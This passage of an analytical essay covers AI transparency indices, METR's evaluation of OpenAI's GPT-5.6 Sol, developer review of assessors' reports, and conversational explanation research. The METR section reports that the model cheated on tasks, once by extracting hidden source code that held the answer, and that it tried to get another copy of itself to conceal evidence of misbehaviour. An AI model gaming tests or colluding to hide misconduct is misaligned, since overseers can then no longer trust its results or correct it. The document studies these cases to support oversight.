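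The comparison is cleaner for three companies, because the team scored the same model on the same indicators both times. After the team sent each company the same request, AI21 Labs's score rose from 25 to 75, Meta's from 54 to 60, and OpenAI's from 48 to 49. These gains must have come from new disclosures or from public information that the team had missed in 2023.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Several companies gained them by stating that they used no human labour to create training data, and a company could get credit for describing its model as capable of "text generation". In 2025 the team raised its standards, replacing 55 indicators, revising 36 and keeping only nine unchanged. The fall in the average from 58 to 41 therefore says little by itself about whether companies became more secretive. These are the scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions:

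| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Excluding AI21 Labs, the five companies average 38, 50 and 38. The stricter indicators probably explain some of the fall, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much energy it used for training.

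The third step provides the best evidence that engagement matters, because the company, the model and the indicators all stay the same. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Part of that rise reflects more accurate scoring rather than greater openness, since a company might have pointed to a page the team had overlooked.

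Companies that take part may also be more open to begin with. The seven that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check without a company's help, such as whether it has released its model's weights. The first group averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the second 3.5. All 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes. On the other four indicators, the first group averaged 2.6 and the second 1.5.

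Writing a report is no guarantee of a high score either. Anthropic left its report to the team, commented on the draft and finished with 46, above four of the seven companies that wrote their own. (One passage gives Anthropic 43, but only 46 fits the published average.)

Asking a company for information seems to raise its transparency score by perhaps ten points if the company is willing to answer. It has little effect on the others, whose share has grown. In 2024, 74% of the companies the assessors approached agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. One company refused, saying that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

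### How companies influence the questions

Conversations with companies also changed the index. It now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the organisation that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

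These changes are defensible. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, and it would be unfair to treat that as secrecy. But the developer now scores the point without giving readers the energy figure.

The team also gave companies examples of good answers, and IBM copied their format for almost every indicator. That makes IBM's report easy to compare with others, but it also means a high score partly reflects skill in writing for the scorers.

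Companies that refuse to answer may give a reason. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's reason was that the information was proprietary. Google was more specific. It argued, for example, that figures on computing, combined with a model's size and design, could help competitors and criminals work out its methods. Readers can weigh that argument against the fact that IBM published such figures, though for a much smaller model.

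The questions led to new disclosures on at least one sensitive subject, how companies protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some made these disclosures because of the index.

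### What METR agreed to for GPT-5.6 Sol

The index team uses only information that companies are willing to make public, so it doesn't need permission to publish a low score. METR accepted tighter conditions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post.

In return, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, benchmark scores, and reports of incidents inside the company. It also updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about key safety claims, written for an earlier pilot. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR wrote that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 had made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Written answers are easy to update and put the company on record, though an assessor may be unable to verify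 them.

METR needed this help because its own measurement was inconclusive. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

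| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust. One of the evaluation's main conclusions was still that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR based this on the long-term trend and on scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating.

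In some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, because this suggested that it would also catch worse ones. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that OpenAI passed on the worst incidents it knew about. METR also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, and that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out.

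METR was unusually open about the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. It said both sides understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions or softened anything. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

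A veto over publication can do harm even when nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether any reports were blocked. Suppose assessors examine the loan models of 20 vendors and write 14 favourable reports and 6 unfavourable ones. If the six vendors with unfavourable reports block publication, the public sees only the 14 favourable ones and has less reason to trust each of them. In this case the published post included the model's high rate of cheating, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't use its review to remove unfavourable findings.

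METR can avoid such terms by working without the developer. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement. All three were of models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. An assessor who works this way can publish freely but doesn't learn about incidents inside the company.

### Risk reports at several companies

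METR has also run risk assessments at several companies at once. The first, in February and March 2026, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and led to METR's findings on rogue deployments. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped negotiate the agreements. METR could test each company's models and read non-public material about their capabilities and controls. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report. It ran a second round from August to October.

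Private reports let an assessor give engineers details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish, but readers of the public report can't check whether it fairly reflects the private one. Working with several companies probably strengthens the assessor's position, because a developer that withholds what its rivals have supplied has to explain why.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a better model for handling corrections. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR read the argument, along with non-public material from Anthropic, and wrote a review. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, so METR wrote a second review that took them into account.

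METR (2026) published both versions of its review in May, with an appendix on how they differed. It recommended the original because that version assessed Anthropic's report as METR first received it. Anthropic could correct its report, and readers could still see METR's assessment of the uncorrected report. If METR had published only the second review, outsiders could not have told how much the first draft needed correcting.

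### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn much of what they know from conversations with staff, and these depend on staff knowing what they may say. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

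Both men linked their dismissal to contact with assessors. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

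Wang gave a different account, writing that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside assessor. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the main requests in a letter the three had published, including that it keep working with outside assessors.

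Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has kept its evidence private. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have shared something he wasn't allowed to. METR declined to comment, but it relies on OpenAI for access, so it might have declined whatever it thought of the dismissals.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. METR was also one of the four assessors in OpenAI's November agreements.

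The dismissals could reduce how much employees tell assessors, whichever account is right. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less than they are allowed to. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff who deal with assessors a written list of what they may share, and by putting any alleged breach in writing.

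### Corrections, vetoes and fees

A developer's involvement can make an assessment more accurate or less honest, sometimes through the same exchange.

| Exchange | How it can help | How it can do harm | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer comments on a draft | It corrects a misread figure or explains an odd result | It talks the assessor into a softer conclusion | Publish both versions, or a list of changes |
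| The developer checks for secrets | It removes details that criminals could use | It removes an embarrassing finding along with them | Limit the check to agreed categories, and mark every deletion |
| The developer grants access | The assessor sees internal records | She avoids criticism that might cost her access to the next model | Fix the terms for several models in advance |
| The developer pays | The assessor can afford to do the work | She needs the developer's business again next year | Have somebody else choose and pay her |

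Marking deletions works only if a report is published. To deal with blocked reports, the developer and the assessor could announce each assessment before it starts, with its scope and a date for the results. In the loan vendor example, readers would then know that 20 assessments had begun and that six had produced no published report. They still wouldn't know what the assessors had found in those six, but the vendors would have to explain the missing reports.

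A ban on deletions would go too far, because an assessor might not realise that a harmless-looking detail would help somebody get round a safeguard. It would be better for a third person whom both sides trust to decide disputes over whether a passage is sensitive. That person would need clearance to read the material and enough expertise to understand it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund such work, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An assessor paid from a pooled fund could report unfavourably on one developer without losing her next job, provided that the developers who pay into the fund don't choose who gets the work.

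Even METR, which takes no payment from developers, depends on them for access, and a company that disliked one of its reports could give METR less time or information for the next model. A legal duty to admit qualified assessors would prevent this, unlike pooled funding or a ban on fees, but the law would have to specify the information and time assessors get. Otherwise, a developer could comply while telling them very little.

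Assessors can also have ties to developers that don't involve a contract. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that it had finalised all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague checked his work. Disclosing the tie lets readers look more closely at Google's score, though it doesn't remove the tie.

### Confidential review by the US government

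A government can examine a model without depending on the developer for income, and it can draw on secret information, such as what its intelligence agencies know about hacking. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing advanced models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, though participation is voluntary, at least formally.

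De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. In the eight weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. About 100 approved organisations had access to models under the informal process, but the government had not published how it chose them.

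GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have gone through both kinds of scrutiny. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post, but anyone can read METR's estimates, its doubts and the terms under which it worked. The public can't tell whether the government's review was more thorough, though it may have been.

De Mooy accepts that officials should review such models before release and may need to keep technical findings secret, but she objects to secrecy about the process. She notes that export rules on encryption long stated which products they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants officials to publish the criteria that make a model subject to review, along with yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. If officials restrict a model, they should promptly say so and state the basis. The developer should get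 written reasons and a right of appeal, and should be free to release the model if the review deadline passes without a decision.

Publishing the yearly figures would help people interpret developers' claims without revealing anything about how to attack a system. De Mooy notes that because the review is voluntary, the government can encourage companies to take part by letting them say that their models successfully completed it. A bank that read such a statement couldn't tell whether the government had examined anything relevant to lending, or whether any model had ever failed.

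## Explanation as a conversation with users and the public

Assessors can send a developer their questions, but a refused loan applicant usually just gets a letter. She may learn from it that her debts were too high, but not why her brother, who owes as much, got a loan. A loan officer could probably answer that in a minute. Some researchers argue that people normally explain things by question and answer, and that AI systems should do the same.

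### Why one text cannot suit every reader

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Three of his conclusions support the argument:

- People ask why one thing happened rather than another. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and not her brother.
- They expect one or two causes, not a complete list.
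- The person explaining chooses those causes according to what the listener seems to know already.

Whoever writes the bank's letters doesn't know which comparison an applicant has in mind or what she already knows, so they can't choose the right causes to give her. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which people read a police report about a man charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. Their explanations of the same event changed with what they believed the partner knew.

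Research by Tetlock and Boettger suggests that the bank would make the letter worse if it tried to avoid the problem by putting everything in. They told people how many hours a week a student studied and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, people gave less weight to the hours. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when people knew that someone had picked the details at random. Readers seem to assume that whatever they are told is relevant, so twenty true facts in a letter could obscure the two that mattered.

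*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes a more demanding kind of conversation, in which the explainer asks questions to find gaps in the other person's understanding ("monitoring") and adjusts the help to fit ("scaffolding"). The subject may also change along the way. For example, an applicant who starts by asking about her debts may realize she mainly wants to know whether to apply again.

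*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that the philosopher Ruben doubts whether explanations always involve a comparison, and thinks older theories could handle the ones that do. But the argument doesn't need every explanation to be a comparison, because readers would still differ in what they know. A more practical reply to the argument is to write explanations in layers. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes developers, theorists, ethicists and users, who ask "why?" for different reasons, and considers a layered explanation as an alternative to a separate one for each group. Layers work well for differences that a writer can predict, but they wouldn't help with the question about the brother.

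Researchers worry most that a fluent exchange may make people more confident without better informing them. Asking people whether they understood won't reveal this. Miller cites the philosopher Douglas Walton, who proposed that the explainer finish by testing the listener with new questions that can't be answered by repeating the explanation.

### How a conversational explainer works

Conversational explainers are older than language models. In the early 1990s Alison Cawsey built EDGE, which explained technical subjects in dialogue and kept a record of what the user seemed to know. She tested it only informally, on a few people.

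*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, three-step design for models that score or classify people.

1. A language model translates the user's question into a command in a small programming language.
2. The software runs the command on the model that the user is asking about.
3. It puts the result into words.

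Suppose the applicant types, "What if my debts had been ordinary?" The command changes her debts and reruns the loan model. In the simplified loan model used earlier, the new score is 40, enough for a loan. Other commands calculate the importance of each input, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the loan model's mistakes. The numbers come from the loan model, so the explanation doesn't rely on a language model's guess about how the loan model works, which is an advantage over asking a language model to explain its own recommendation.

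The translation can still go wrong. Suppose she then asks, "And if I'd had an ordinary income instead?" The correct command restores her real debts before changing her income, which gives a score of 35 and a refusal. If the software ignores "instead" and keeps both changes, it reports a score of 50 and a loan.

The best version of TalkToModel produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about a diabetes dataset and 63.5% about a German credit dataset. It did so for only 44.6% of the credit questions that required combinations of operations absent from its training data. Some mismatches may have been harmless, and current language models would probably do much better. But Slack and colleagues restricted the translator to valid commands, so a misunderstood question can still produce a fluent answer. TalkToModel partly guards against this by restating the conditions in its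 reply. If the applicant reads the reply carefully, she might notice that it assumes both an ordinary income and ordinary debts.

The system answers questions and can refer back to earlier ones, but unlike a good human explainer, it doesn't monitor whether the user has understood, because none of its commands tests for this.

### What people learned and what they liked

Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers and 13 graduate students in machine learning answer ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard, then compared the two.

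| Participants who agreed that TalkToModel was better | Healthcare workers | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to use | 82% | 85% |
| More confident in their answers | 78% | 69% |
| Felt faster | 84% | 85% |
| More likely to use it in future | 73% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues report that participants were also more effective with TalkToModel. However, the test mostly involved looking things up. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, which a participant could answer by typing the question into TalkToModel. The results show that conversation helps people find facts about a model, but not that people could use those facts to judge when the model was wrong.

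*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested that with 306 people and a loan task. Participants read an applicant's details and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They could then change their decision after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some could also explore the model's reasons, and one group could question an assistant based on GPT-4, an older language model.

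| Explanation | Average time | Final decisions correct | Correct first decisions kept when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 min | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed options | 52 min | 67% | 23% |
| The same, built around the participant's own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 min | 63% | 11% |

The explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was good or bad. People who were wrong at first and got good advice took it 35% of the time without an explanation and 60% of the time with the fixed-option chat. The gains from following good advice and the losses from following bad advice roughly cancelled out, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The GPT-4 group spent 40 minutes longer than the group with no explanation and did about as well.

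He and colleagues also measured understanding by comparing the three inputs participants considered most important with the ones SHAP ranked highest. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group given an explanation. The measure is imperfect, because someone could understand which inputs the model relied on and still think others mattered more. He and colleagues claim in the abstract that conversation improved understanding, but they report in the results section that they found no support for that hypothesis.

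People's opinions of the explanations revealed little of this. They rated all the explanation tools about equally useful. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that the GPT-4 assistant raised trust, but people who used the assistant reported slightly less trust than those who used the other tools, and the difference could be due to chance. A bank that surveyed its loan officers could therefore miss a serious problem that would show up in their decisions.

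A smaller experiment came closer to Walton's examination. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bicycle rentals with the help of a readable model. They had trained the model on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Half the participants could question a language-model assistant while they practised, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers then took away both the assistant and the page and tested everyone.

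| Result | Assistant | Fixed page |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues expect a larger sample to make little difference, which seems too confident because their results for understanding are compatible with the assistant being anywhere from about 9 points worse to 15 points better. Participants also made little use of the help, and every group was offered some, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was useful.

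*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* proposes having language models challenge an explanation instead of smoothing over its weaknesses. That seems worth testing, but He and colleagues have already tried something similar. They built one version of their chat around participants' own reasons to make them think harder, and it did not significantly improve participants' reliance on the advice.

For now, a conversational explainer looks useful for someone who has a specific question and a way to check the answer, but the evidence that it helps people catch a model's mistakes is weak. An explainer may also do harm if applicants mistake the bank's assistant for a neutral party. Miller describes a study in which people heard about a car accident from either a bystander or the driver. They trusted the bystander more, and later remembered false details from the bystander's account as facts.

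### Two citizens' juries

Conversation can also help a public body decide what explanations people should get. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute used two citizens' juries to help decide this. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

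The juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors were recruited to reflect the wider population in characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Expert witnesses briefed them on AI and the law, and jurors could question the witnesses before discussing the issues in small groups. They then compared three imaginary systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between on both.

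| Scenario | What jurors tended to prefer |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | Accuracy |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | Accuracy |
| Screening job applicants | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |
| Choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |

Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of a wrong decision and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation thought it would help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. A refused borrower is probably more like the job applicant, although the jurors didn't consider lending.

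The organisers assumed a conflict between accuracy and explanation when they asked jurors to choose between them. If Cynthia Rudin is right that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, the jurors answered sensibly, but a recruiter may not have to make that choice.

### Later exercises, and what they changed

The juries seem to have influenced official advice. The Commissioner's interim report listed the importance of context among its main findings. In their 2020 guidance, the two bodies advised organisations to fit an explanation to its setting, including how urgent the decision is and who will read the explanation. The guidance might have been the same without the juries, and it isn't binding.

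In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, and the research firm BritainThinks worked with 36 members of the public for three weeks on how the government should disclose its use of algorithms. Participants wanted a short, simple description of each algorithm that public bodies use, with the technical detail available for experts to examine. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published later that year, has those two tiers.

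The public helped to decide what a record should look like but had no power to make a department produce one. The government made the standard compulsory for its departments in 2024, but in November of that year *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered an AI system since the requirement began. Departments have published dozens of records since that report.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger deliberation in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that are human-like or that use past conversations, as long as people were informed. This is compatible with the low ranking of AI labels in the survey by Smith and colleagues, because people can support disclosure in general and still find other information more useful. It is unclear whether Meta changed any product because of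 the deliberation.

Two other developers have reported specific changes. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities, to the published rules for its Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour the company intends. It then revised some passages but declined to make other changes. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

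Consultation had little apparent effect in Amsterdam, which developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city consulted a council that represents benefit claimants, and its members objected to the whole idea. Officials went ahead with a trial in 2023. They abandoned the model only after the trial showed that it was biased and no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

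The council had opposed any model, while officials mostly wanted advice on how to build a fair one. In the British and OpenAI examples, the public influenced the content of a document that the organisation already planned to publish. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but consultation may well have more influence over how an organisation discloses a system than over whether it uses one. An organisation could at least say beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards publish each recommendation alongside the organisation's response.

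### What participation costs and who is missing

The two citizens' juries took 180 days of jurors' time. They also needed facilitators, expert witnesses, and people to write a briefing that neither side would consider slanted. The briefing deserves particular care, because jurors who know nothing else about a system will judge it by the figures the organisers give them.

Smaller exercises are much cheaper. After their survey, Smith and colleagues invited 20 users to three two-hour design sessions on Zoom and paid each person $40 a session, or $2,400 if everyone attended. In the first session, participants listed what they wanted from AI transparency, read about three cases in which AI had given misleading results, and voted on the features they would have liked to see. Experiments can cost even less. Kruschel and colleagues paid their participants £7.46 for an average of 74 minutes, or about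 £6 an hour, plus a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions. Low pay may have been one reason people asked the assistant so little.

Smith and colleagues picked their 20 participants at random, but only from survey respondents who had volunteered for more. Two-thirds of those in the first session lived in the United States. Only 12 of the survey's 400 respondents came from the poorest group of countries, which contains a large part of the world's population. People without a reliable internet connection can't join a Zoom session, and night workers or parents of small children may be unable to give up five days even for good pay.

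A sample that reflects the population can also leave out the people a system affects most. If an algorithm had refused loans to 5% of the public, a jury of 18 would include, on average, about one of those people, who would have to speak for all of them. Amsterdam's council avoided this problem because it represented benefit claimants, but its members would not have been a fair sample of taxpayers. A bank redesigning its refusal letters should start with people who have received one, and pay them for their time.
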